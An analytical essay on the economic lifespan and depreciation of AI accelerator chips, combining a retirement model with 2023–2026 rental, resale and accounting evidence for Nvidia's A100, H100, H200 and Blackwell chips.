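| Age | Rent, no chip-tied software | Resale price | Rent, chip-tied gains of 1.5x a year | Resale price |
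|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 year | 67% | 48% | 45% | 9% |
| 2 years | 45% | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 years | 30% | 4% | switched off | 0% |
| 4 years | 20% | 0% | switched off | 0% |

Resale prices fall faster than rents because running costs take a growing share of the revenue. Whelan's model has the same feature, which explains why used mainframes lost a larger percentage of their value each year as they aged. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes a language-model service built from second-hand GPUs, reports a similar acceleration in the decline of used prices for Nvidia's V100 and A100.

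The last column describes an owner taken by surprise. When news arrives that chip-tied software will improve by 1.5 times a year, a brand-new chip immediately loses half its value, before its rent has fallen.

A buyer who expected this wouldn't pay the old price for the chip. Either its maker would have to charge less, or companies would buy fewer chips until the price of output rose enough to justify the purchase. If the price of new chips stayed the same, their initial revenue would have to rise from 5 to 7.9 times their running cost, and they would last 2.6 years instead of 2.0. The simple rule therefore overstates the effect on chips whose buyers foresaw the software, and is more accurate for chips that companies already own.

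Boucekkine, del Río and Martínez (2006), in *Technological Progress, Obsolescence and Depreciation*, proved a more general version of this result for a whole economy. Faster embodied progress shortens the lifetime of equipment, but less than proportionally, so doubling the rate of progress cuts the lifetime by less than half.

They also found that disembodied progress, the equivalent of general software, slightly lengthens the life of equipment. Faster growth raises interest rates, so a machine has to earn for longer to repay its cost. The exact cancellation of g_g is therefore a simplification, though software for a single industry would hardly affect interest rates. The same effect limits their proof that embodied progress shortens equipment's life. The proof covers lifetimes of up to 33 or 66 years at the two rates of decline they consider. At the pace of AI chips, with their other assumptions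 unchanged, it would cover lifetimes of only up to about five years, which is still longer than the four years in the example.

### How large a lead makes a chip unprofitable

Under the retirement rule, a new chip with 50 percent more performance lowers an older chip's revenue by a third. The older chip then stops covering its running costs only if those costs took more than two thirds of its revenue before the drop. But popular accounts often treat a chip as finished once a better one is on sale. Tom's Hardware's *GPU depreciation could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers* (2025), for example, suggests that a new chip with 50 percent more performance could make a data centre of older ones "decidedly unprofitable".

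An owner who borrowed to buy the chip could still go bankrupt, because the loan payments don't fall when the rent does. But whoever bought the chip from the lenders would have good reason to keep it running. A chip can therefore be a bad investment without having a short economic life, and much of the concern about AI chips is about bad investments.

A much larger lead could end a chip's life immediately. Tom's Hardware also reports that Jensen Huang joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell was readily available, you "couldn't give Hoppers away". SemiAnalysis put Blackwell's performance per dollar at 9.7 times the H100's at 40 tokens a second per user. With running costs at a fifth of revenue, a fivefold lead is enough to make the older chip unprofitable. So Huang's joke would be about right for that kind of work if buyers could get all the Blackwell chips they wanted and H100 owners had no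 other use for theirs.

### Evidence from personal computers

Personal computers offer a test of how much demanding software can add to the loss of value caused by better hardware. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2003), in a conference draft of *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, compared new and used prices for 3,135 listings of Compaq and Gateway computers from 1990 to 2001. The average used computer sold for about 9 percent of its original price, although it could still do everything it did when new.

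Measured in logarithms, just under 60 percent of the loss in value came from the falling price of equivalent new computers, which corresponds to g_h. About a quarter came from obsolescence, and most of the rest was the immediate drop when a computer became second-hand. Wear contributed almost nothing. Geske and colleagues attribute the obsolescence to programmers writing more demanding software as hardware became cheaper. Owners couldn't catch up by combining old machines, since two 200-megahertz computers can't run a program that needs 400 megahertz.

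Obsolescence removed about half as much value each year as cheaper new computers did. If the same ratio held for AI chips, chip-tied software would improve by about 1.22 times a year, and the chip in the example would last 2.7 years. The Hopper comparison gave nearly the same result, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The study measured obsolescence by how far a computer lagged behind new models in speed, memory and processor generation, so it measured software's demands only indirectly.

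Other things equal, a processor one generation old did not clearly lower the price, while one three generations old lowered it by 58 percent. This differs from the popular claim that the first new generation causes most of an AI chip's loss in value.

In the study's most direct test of software incompatibility, computers that couldn't run Windows 95 well sold for nearly 80 percent more than otherwise similar ones, so losing access to important new software didn't by itself make a computer worthless. To explain the higher prices, Geske and colleagues suggest that some buyers didn't want Windows 95, or that businesses upgrading to it had sold off unusually good machines.

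Buyers can also prepare for new software. Feenstra and Knittel (2004) argued in *Re-Assessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* that people who expected more demanding programs bought more powerful computers than they needed at the time. Companies that bought Blackwell chips early similarly paid for 4-bit circuits before most software used them well.

Chip-tied software at first helps these owners by raising the output of the chips they have. They start to lose only when new software needs the next generation of chips. If the chip in the example gets the chip-tied gains for its first two years and misses later ones, it lasts 3.0 years instead of 2.0.

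### When power or space is limited

The rule assumes that a company can install new chips without removing old ones. If its data centre has no spare power, the company has to choose between them. Suppose a kilowatt of old chips earns $5,000 a year after running costs. A kilowatt of new chips would earn $15,000, but buying them costs the equivalent of $8,000 a year, which leaves $7,000. With plenty of power, the company would run both and make $12,000. If it has only one kilowatt, it should replace the old chips, even though they are still profitable.

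The profit that new chips would make in the same place acts as an additional running cost. Writing it as S gives

T = ln(R₀ ÷ (C + S)) ÷ (g_h + g_k)

If S equals C and revenue follows the same path as before, the chip's economic life in the example falls from 4.0 years to 2.3, or from 2.0 to 1.1 with chip-tied software. When power is the limit, g_h should measure output per watt instead of output per dollar.

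In MLPerf's tests of total output, Rubin did only about 1.1 times as much work per watt as the GB300, which would rarely justify replacing working chips. In the strictest test of response speed, it did 2.3 times as much. A data centre that sells fast answers therefore has more reason to upgrade than one that processes documents overnight.

Data centres in orbit are an extreme case, because their power supply is fixed once they are launched. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) treats obsolescence like a failure rate and adds the two together. Compared with a system that always has the newest chips, the computing delivered over T years is proportional to

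(1 − e^(−(λ + g)T)) ÷ (λ + g)

where λ is the rate of permanent failures and g is the growth of performance per watt. If nothing fails and performance per watt grows 40 percent a year, five years in orbit deliver as much as 2.4 years with chips that are always new. The paper recommends replacing only the computing cartridges. Replacing whole units every four years would mean launching ten times the mass. On the ground too, early replacement is more attractive when a company can keep the building, power supply and cooling.

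### When chips are scarce

If manufacturers can't make enough new chips, the cost of producing output on new chips no longer sets the price of that output. Customers bid for whatever computing capacity is available, so an old chip can earn more than it did when it was new.

General software no longer cancels out in this case. Its effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If software multiplies the output of every chip by s while the number of chips and everything else stay the same, each chip's revenue changes by a factor of

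s^(1 − 1/ε)

Suppose software triples output. If ε, the price elasticity of demand, is 2, the price falls by a factor of only 1.7, because cheaper AI attracts many more users, and every chip earns 1.7 times as much as before. If ε is 1, revenue per chip doesn't change. If ε is 0.5, the price falls ninefold and revenue per chip falls to a third. Better algorithms can therefore make old chips more or less valuable during a shortage.

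Growing demand can hide the disadvantage that chip-tied software creates for old chips. Suppose new chips supply half of all output and chip-tied software doubles what they produce, so total output rises by half. With a demand elasticity of 2, the price falls by 18 percent, and so does the old chip's revenue. If demand at any given price also doubles, the price instead rises by 15 percent, so the old chip earns 15 percent more and the new chip earns 2.3 times as much. In both cases, the old chip's revenue halves relative to the new chip's.

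### When old chips can do other work

Many tasks, such as running small image models, don't need the newest software. The owner of an old chip can move it to whichever task pays best, so its economic life is the longest that any available task offers:

T = the largest value of ln(Rᵢ ÷ C) ÷ (g_h + g_k,i)

where Rᵢ is the chip's initial revenue in task i and g_k,i is the chip-tied gain in that task.

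Suppose the chip in the example could also do simpler work that gains nothing from chip-tied software but initially pays only three fifths as much. The owner would start with the better-paid work, switch to the simpler work after about 15 months, and retire the chip after 2.8 years instead of 2.0.

However, there has to be enough of the simpler work. If every owner moves old chips to the same task, the price of that task falls below the price assumed in the rule, and owners shut down the oldest or least efficient chips first. Chip-tied software could also come to be used for that task later.

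Companies moved older equipment to less demanding jobs long before AI. Whelan gives the example of offices that bought laser printers and kept their inkjets as backups. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years, then for lighter work for several more. This is good evidence that chips can physically last that long, but a public research centre doesn't have to earn a market rent on them.

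Software can also give old chips new uses. *DumpsterCluster* uses V100s that sold for about $60 each to run a language model with 70 billion weights. At 16 bits the weights take up 140 gigabytes, and each chip has only 16 gigabytes of memory, so the software has to divide the model among at least nine chips. Better software for dividing models makes old chips more useful, as long as their output covers the cost of electricity and maintenance, which even a purchase price close to zero doesn't reduce.

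*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues more broadly that moving chips to easier tasks and recovering their cost within a few quarters largely removes the concern about obsolescence. Fast payback protects the owner from a loss, but it doesn't extend the chip's economic life, because even a chip that has paid for itself should be switched off when it earns less than it costs to run.

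### What each case predicts

| Conditions | Rent of an old chip | Resale price | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of chips and power, one kind of work | falls steadily, faster with chip-tied software | falls faster than the rent | when rent no longer covers running costs |
| Limited power or space | still above running costs when the owner removes the chip | above zero if another site has spare power | early at full sites, later elsewhere |
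| Scarce chips | can rise | can rise, but by less than the rent if buyers expect the shortage to end | delayed |
| Other work available | falls quickly, then more slowly after the move | supported by earnings from the other work | delayed, after a period of lighter use |

Several of these conditions can hold at once, so an old chip's rent alone isn't enough to tell whether chip-tied software is lowering its value. The ratio of its rent to a new chip's is more informative. If new software raises the new chip's output from five times the old one's to ten times on the same work, the old chip's rent should fall from a fifth of the new one's to a tenth, even if a shortage is raising both rents. If the ratio stays the same, customers are probably using old chips for work that doesn't need the new software.

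## What has happened to older chips

By the end of 2025 companies had almost stopped buying new H100s, yet renting one cost more in 2026 than it had a year earlier. Both can be true because buying newer chips doesn't take the older ones out of use.

### Purchases, capacity and retirements

In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia's H100 and H200 accounted for 71 percent of the spending on AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, or about $23 billion. By the fourth quarter of 2025, their share had fallen to 1 percent, or $0.6 billion, and Blackwell chips accounted for 79 percent. The A100's share had fallen earlier, from 20 percent at the start of 2023 to 1 percent at the end of that year. These figures partly reflect what Nvidia chose to manufacture, so they don't show that demand for the older chips had disappeared.

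Capacity changes more slowly. Multiplying each quarter's spending on a chip by the chip's performance per dollar gives the computing power sold, and adding this up for all chips and quarters since the start of 2023 gives a rough estimate of total capacity. The estimate leaves out chips sold before then and still counts chips that have failed or that owners have removed.

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
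|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, share of the quarter's spending | 71% | 1% |
| H100 and H200, share of computing power sold since 2023 | 65% | 19% |
| Blackwell, share of computing power sold since 2023 | 0% | 48% |
| H100 and H200, total computing power (2024 = 100) | 100 | 148 |
| All tracked chips, total computing power (2024 = 100) | 100 | 496 |

The H100 and H200's share of total computing power fell by more than two thirds, although none of these chips left service. Their combined computing power grew by half because companies kept buying them for another year, but the total grew fivefold. Blackwell's share falls from 48 percent to about 43 percent if the GB300 is counted at its 16-bit speed. Epoch counts chips when they are sold, and some of the newest ones were probably not yet installed in a data centre.

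Retirements are the hardest of the three to measure. Companies seldom announce that they have removed a chip and rarely publish failure rates, so most of the evidence is about old chips still in use. Google has said it still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that sells data on chip rents, reports that customers were renting 74 percent of the A100s on offer in March 2026 and 90 percent in September, even though the number on offer had risen by 13 percent. Epoch's table shows no A100 sales after 2023, so the additional chips presumably came from owners who no longer needed them or from contracts that had ended.

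Rental listings show only the survivors, however. A chip that failed and went to a recycler doesn't appear in them.

Old chips can also stay in use after a customer gives them up, because their owner can rent them to someone else. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis told its clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s owned by SpaceX, which rents out AI chips on a large scale. According to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*, SpaceX was already offering them to other customers for early 2027, at about $5 an hour each. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputes that Anthropic wants less capacity.

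### Predictions of a short life

In 2025 many people expected older chips to lose their value quickly. That March, Jensen Huang joked that nobody would take a Hopper chip once Blackwell was plentiful. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that until late 2025 most of the industry expected rental prices for the H100 and H200 to drop considerably, because Blackwell could do the same computing for much less.

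In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused large cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming that their chips would last too long. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He reasoned that Nvidia replaces its products every two or three years, so companies shouldn't be lengthening the assumed life of their equipment. Barchart's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate, and Why Does It Matter* reports his estimate that the companies would understate their costs by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

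*Depreciation* (DSHR, 2025), a blog post by an early Nvidia employee, compared AI chips with the machines that earn Bitcoin by solving mathematical puzzles. One estimate put the economic life of those machines at 16 months, because more power-efficient ones kept arriving, but their owners spread the cost over five years in their accounts. After 16 months, a machine that was no longer worth running would still have been listed at 73 percent of its price.

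Bitcoin machines are close to the worst case for an owner. They can do only one job, and the network pays out a fixed number of new coins however many machines compete, so a more efficient machine takes earnings from the others. But owners can move AI chips to other work, and total spending on AI can grow. Burry's argument also has a gap, because a better chip doesn't necessarily push the old one's earnings below its running cost. Whether chips last two years or six therefore depends on how quickly their rents fall.

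### Rents from 2023 to 2026

The hourly price of renting an H100 depends on how it is measured. In mid-October 2026, an index of transactions at smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an earlier transaction price with a later advertised price could therefore show a rise of more than a quarter even if neither measure had changed.

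The longest consistent series comes from SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year contracts. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range for each period, and the table shows its midpoint.

| Period | H100, one-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 |
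| October 2025 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 |

The rent fell by about 21 percent a year up to October 2025. If it had fallen as fast as Epoch estimates chip price-performance improved, it would have dropped to about $1.13. It fell only from $2.00 to $1.70 in the year when Blackwell took over new purchases. Forecasters in 2025 correctly predicted that the rent would fall, but it fell more slowly than they expected, even before the market turned.

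Then, within six months, the rent returned to its level of the second quarter of 2024. By March 2026 some owners were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and when SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 Hopper chips, half had none left. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals, so it knows the market well but also has a commercial interest in it.

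Short-term rents fell in the first quarter of 2026 while contract rents were rising. Ornn's index shows short-term rents for the H100 and the B200 dropping to about 23 percent below their January level. They recovered in the spring, and Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in May that the H100's rent had risen 63 percent in a month. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang talks AI's insatiable appetite for GPUs* quotes Huang saying at the World Economic Forum in January that short-term rents were rising even for chips two generations old, but by Ornn's measure that statement was premature.

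In October 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to calculate how much rents had risen since January. Two news reports of its findings give different figures. The first column is from *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, and the second is from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

| Chip | Generation | Rise in rent, iXBT | Rise in rent, Asianet Newsable |
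|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Hopper | 143% | 160% |
| B200 | Blackwell | 111% | 120% |
| H100 | Hopper | 54% | 35% |
| A100 | Ampere | 9% | some rise, no figure |

Newsable also gives a range of 9 to 143 percent, but as the amount by which rents exceeded what steady depreciation over six years would predict. iXBT may have mistaken those figures for the rise in rents. The order is still the same in both reports, which matters more here than the exact numbers.

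Rents rose for every chip, but they rose less for the H100 and the A100 than for the B200. Relative to the B200's rent, the H100's fell by 27 percent on iXBT's figures and by 39 percent on Newsable's, and the A100's fell by about half. Software that needs the newest chips would produce this pattern during a shortage. However, the H200's rent rose by 15 to 18 percent relative to the B200's. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100 and lacks the same circuits, so it can't do 4-bit arithmetic or run the Blackwell version of FlashAttention-4 either. If such software had driven the change, the H200's rent should also have fallen relative to the B200's.

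The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having more memory. Larger models and longer agent sessions need that memory, which would explain why rental prices rose sharply for the H200 but only slightly for the A100. Trade policy may also have contributed, since the American government said in late 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China.

In early September, a B200 cost about twice as much to rent as an H100. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports a B200 price of $6.38 an hour on Ornn's index, and a user on X put the H100 at $3.28. The B200 is also roughly twice as fast on small image and video models, but on large language models Blackwell's lead per dollar starts at about tenfold. Renters as a group were not paying for that larger lead. By early December the B200 had risen to $8.92, so the ratio may have grown.

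Broader price lists also show old chips losing ground. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, follows advertised prices from 75 providers:

| Year the chips came out | Median, October 2024 | Median, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| 2024 and later | $2.12 | $5.45 |

Prices for the oldest group fell by 40 percent during a general boom, which is the clearest sign of ordinary obsolescence in these data. But the listings change from month to month. Blackwell had hardly reached customers in October 2024, so the first median for the newest group must be based mostly on other chips. The oldest group also started out more expensive than the middle one, which is odd.

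### Resale prices

Any expected loss of value should lower resale prices more than rents. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* gives figures from Silicon Data, another company that tracks this market. Used A100s and H100s sell for well above what they would be worth if they lost value evenly over three or five years, and B200s sell for 158 percent of their original price.

Any price for an A100 bought in 2020 would exceed this standard in 2026, because the chip would be worth nothing by then on either depreciation schedule. The H100 result is more informative, because a chip bought for $30,000 in 2023 would still be worth about $12,000 three years later on the five-year schedule. The B200's price is mainly evidence of a shortage, since nobody would pay 50% more for a used chip if they could promptly buy a new one at the old price.

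One Chinese seller's quote shows how much future rent a buyer may need to recover such prices. In September 2026 the seller offered a complete eight-chip H100 server for 3.4 million yuan, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, and the highest rent for such a server was 85,000 yuan a month. At that rent, the buyer would need 40 months to recover the price, even with free electricity. By then the H100 would be more than seven years old. SMM warns that a single quote is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

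### How long companies say their chips last

Companies don't record the full cost of a chip in the year they buy it. They spread it over the years they expect to use it, usually in equal parts:

yearly depreciation = purchase price ÷ assumed life

The owner of a $30,000 chip records an expense of $5,000 a year if they assume it will be useful for six years, or $10,000 a year if they assume three. The owner has already paid the full price either way, but reported profit differs by $5,000 a year.

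| Company | Assumed life | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 6 years | up from 5 in January 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | raised in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers | down from 6 in January 2025 |
| Nebius | 5 years | up from 4 in January 2026 |
| IREN | 5 years | none reported |

CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN are "neoclouds", younger companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The figures for every company except Amazon come from 天极网's *黄仁勋认为GPU折旧周期实际更长*. CoreWeave attributed its longer depreciation period to continuing progress in hardware performance, software optimization and data centre design. Amazon, in its annual report for 2024, attributed its shorter one to faster development of technology, particularly in AI. Both companies expect progress, but CoreWeave assumes that better software will help the chips it already owns, while Amazon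 assumes that progress will come mainly in new chips.

The choice has large effects on a company in debt. CoreWeave recorded $1.4 billion of depreciation and amortization in the second quarter of 2026. 天极网 cites an outside estimate that a five-year life would have added about $240 million to that expense and turned an operating loss of $49 million into one of about $290 million. The estimate is plausible, since spreading the same cost over five years instead of six raises the expense by a fifth, or $280 million if the full $1.4 billion came from this equipment.

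Accounts can mislead even when the assumed lifespan is accurate, because they spread depreciation equally over the years, while chips lose more of their value early. In the worked example, where a chip lasts four years without chip-tied software, its resale value after one year is 48 percent of the original, but equal yearly depreciation would put it at 75 percent. Burry could therefore be right that depreciation is too low in the early years, even if the chips run for as long as their owners claim. In 2026, however, the market was unusually favourable to those owners, and a six-year schedule looked cautious.

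### Huang's eight years

Huang's view of older chips changed along with the market. In May 2026 he said that chips Nvidia had sold four or five years earlier were gaining value faster than fine wine. UNIAN's *Як хороше вино* (2026) reports the remark and a statement from CoreWeave that demand for the A100, H100, H200 and L40S was still growing. On October 21 Huang told Nvidia's conference in Berlin that a chip's life, which people used to put at four years, was probably eight or more.

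According to IT之家's *英伟达黄仁勋：GPU 寿命可达 8 年以上*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said GPUs can last eight years or more because Nvidia keeps improving the software for chips it has already sold, and because so many companies can use those chips that an owner will always find another customer. Musk said on an earnings call that as models improve, each watt of computing produces more useful intelligence and so becomes more valuable, which he said is why H100s now rent for more than when they were new. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, similarly argued that an hour on a chip is worth more when it yields more tokens.

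But better software for every chip raises rents only if chips are scarce and customers respond to lower prices by spending more in total. Recent evidence casts doubt on the second condition. Citing data from the payments company Ramp and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, United Daily News (2026) reports in *周末鬼故事多一則？* that overall spending on AI had levelled off in late 2026, partly because use hadn't grown in proportion to the fall in token prices.

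Musk's factual claim is also doubtful. The transaction price in October 2026 was $2.74, below the $3.05 price of a one-year contract in early 2023. Individual owners may have done better. IREN's managers told investors in November that they had signed a new contract for H100s at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*.

An eight-year life is possible, however. IREN reports a gross margin of 86 percent on its AI cloud, presumably before depreciation. If running a chip takes the other 14 percent of revenue, rent can fall about sevenfold before it no longer covers running costs. The chip would last at least eight years if its rent fell by no more than about 22 percent a year, and the H100's rent fell by 21 percent a year before the shortage. But IREN earned that margin at boom-year rents and owns its power supply and buildings, so running costs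 probably take a larger share of revenue elsewhere. If rent fell by 33 percent a year, the pace of chip improvement by Epoch's estimate, the same chip would last just under five years.

Nvidia and CoreWeave both profit when people believe that chips stay useful for many years. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to set up a platform meant to raise more than $500 billion for computing equipment. Lenders to such projects accept chips as security, so they need to know what the chips will be worth in several years. Huang has confirmed that Nvidia guarantees the resale value of chips in some of these deals, which lowers borrowing costs for companies like CoreWeave. 中财网 puts Nvidia's total guarantees for its cloud customers at up to $118 billion. These guarantees give Nvidia a reason to promote old chips, but also a reason to make only claims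 it believes, since it will have to pay if the chips' value collapses.

### What buyers expect

People who commit their own money seem less optimistic than Huang. Ornn publishes estimated rents for contracts of different lengths, and a five-year contract costs less per hour than a one-month contract for every chip. From the three-year and five-year prices one can calculate the rent that they imply for the fourth and fifth years:

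implied rent = (60 × five-year price − 36 × three-year price) ÷ 24

The numbers 60, 36 and 24 are months. For the B200, the three-year price is 69.1 percent of the one-month price and the five-year price is 53.8 percent, which implies a price for the last two years of 31 percent of the one-month price.

| Chip | Five-year price | Implied rent in years four and five | Age when a five-year contract ends |
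|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80% | 74% | 11.3 years |
| H100 | 60% | 47% | 9.4 years |
| H200 | 44% | 33% | 7.8 years |
| B200 | 54% | 31% | 7.5 years |
| B300 | 54% | 43% | 6.5 years |

All the prices and rents are percentages of the current one-month price. Rents for the H200 and the B200 rose most in 2026 and are expected to fall most steeply, which suggests that buyers and sellers expect much of the increase to be temporary. The A100's rent had risen least, so it has the smallest gain to lose. Ornn describes these prices as its analysts' estimates, not offers that anyone can accept, and it has an interest because its data will underpin financial contracts on computing prices.

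Signed contracts show a similar discount. IREN reported five-year deals at $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment and shorter ones at more than $40 million. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that older five-year contracts pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. A long contract also reduces the owner's risk of having idle chips, so part of the discount would exist even if everyone expected rents to stay the same.

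### Why older chips became more expensive

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to scarcity. AI agents and image and video generation used much more computing in early 2026, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Contract prices for two common types of memory rose about fourfold and fivefold in a year. Server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned their plans. This protects old chips because fewer new ones arrive to compete with them and each new one has to earn more to justify its cost.

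Better software for old chips fits the timing of the price rise less well. In SemiAnalysis's own speed tests, an H200 server ran DeepSeek-R1 no faster in February 2026 than in October 2025. Between those months, the midpoint of the H100's contract price range rose 22 percent, from $1.70 to about $2.08. But a better model can make each token more useful even if the chip produces no more of them, and Musk's argument depends mostly on that.

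Some work also doesn't need the newest chips. SemiAnalysis notes that training can still be cheapest on H100s. Ornn compared what it costs to produce a million tokens on rented chips that are always busy, using September 2026 rents:

| Chip | Llama 2 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| H200 | $0.32 | $0.35 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, and the six-year-old A100 was the cheapest chip for running it. This result is uncertain because the A100 and H100 figures come from different serving setups, and Ornn estimated the A100's speed on Llama 2. Ornn also says it hasn't shown that demand for open models caused the rise in A100 rents.

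The H100 and H200 rows are harder to explain by suitable work alone. If customers wanted only these tokens and could rent any chip, few would pay $0.26 for what a B200 supplies for $0.16. Either they couldn't get B200s or they were using Hopper chips for something else. Both were probably true in 2026, with scarcity explaining most of the general rise and suitable work explaining why the A100 had any customers.

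The first signs that the shortage might be easing appeared in late November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天* quotes an executive at an AI service company as saying that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Ornn's B200 index dropped 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24, and SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* reports Musk's reply that rents for large clusters were still rising and that only groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper. According to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*, the research firm New Street thought SpaceX was just giving small customers the price that large ones already paid. The main indexes still showed fairly stable rents in early December, but they draw mostly on smaller cloud companies and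 miss much of what the largest ones do.

The three explanations predict different outcomes if supply catches up. If scarcity alone is supporting old chips' rents, they would drop towards the cost of running the chips. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* forecasts such a drop from about 2028. If suitable work is the main support, A100 rents should fall less than B200 rents, and providers should keep their A100s busy. If better software is responsible, repeated speed tests on old chips should show output rising before rents do, with no such increase for chips that received no improvements.

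Measuring the effect of chip-tied software requires a narrower test, because the B200 also differs from older chips in memory and speed. The best test would compare H200 and B200 rents before and after the release of an important program that works only on Blackwell chips, such as the B200. So far the H200's rent has kept pace with the B200's over the year as a whole, but not in every month. Between early March and mid-April 2026, the gap between them grew from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour, according to the venture investor Tunguz, who links the jumps to the release of new models. Records of which jobs customers run on which chips would be better evidence than any price index, but cloud companies don't share them.
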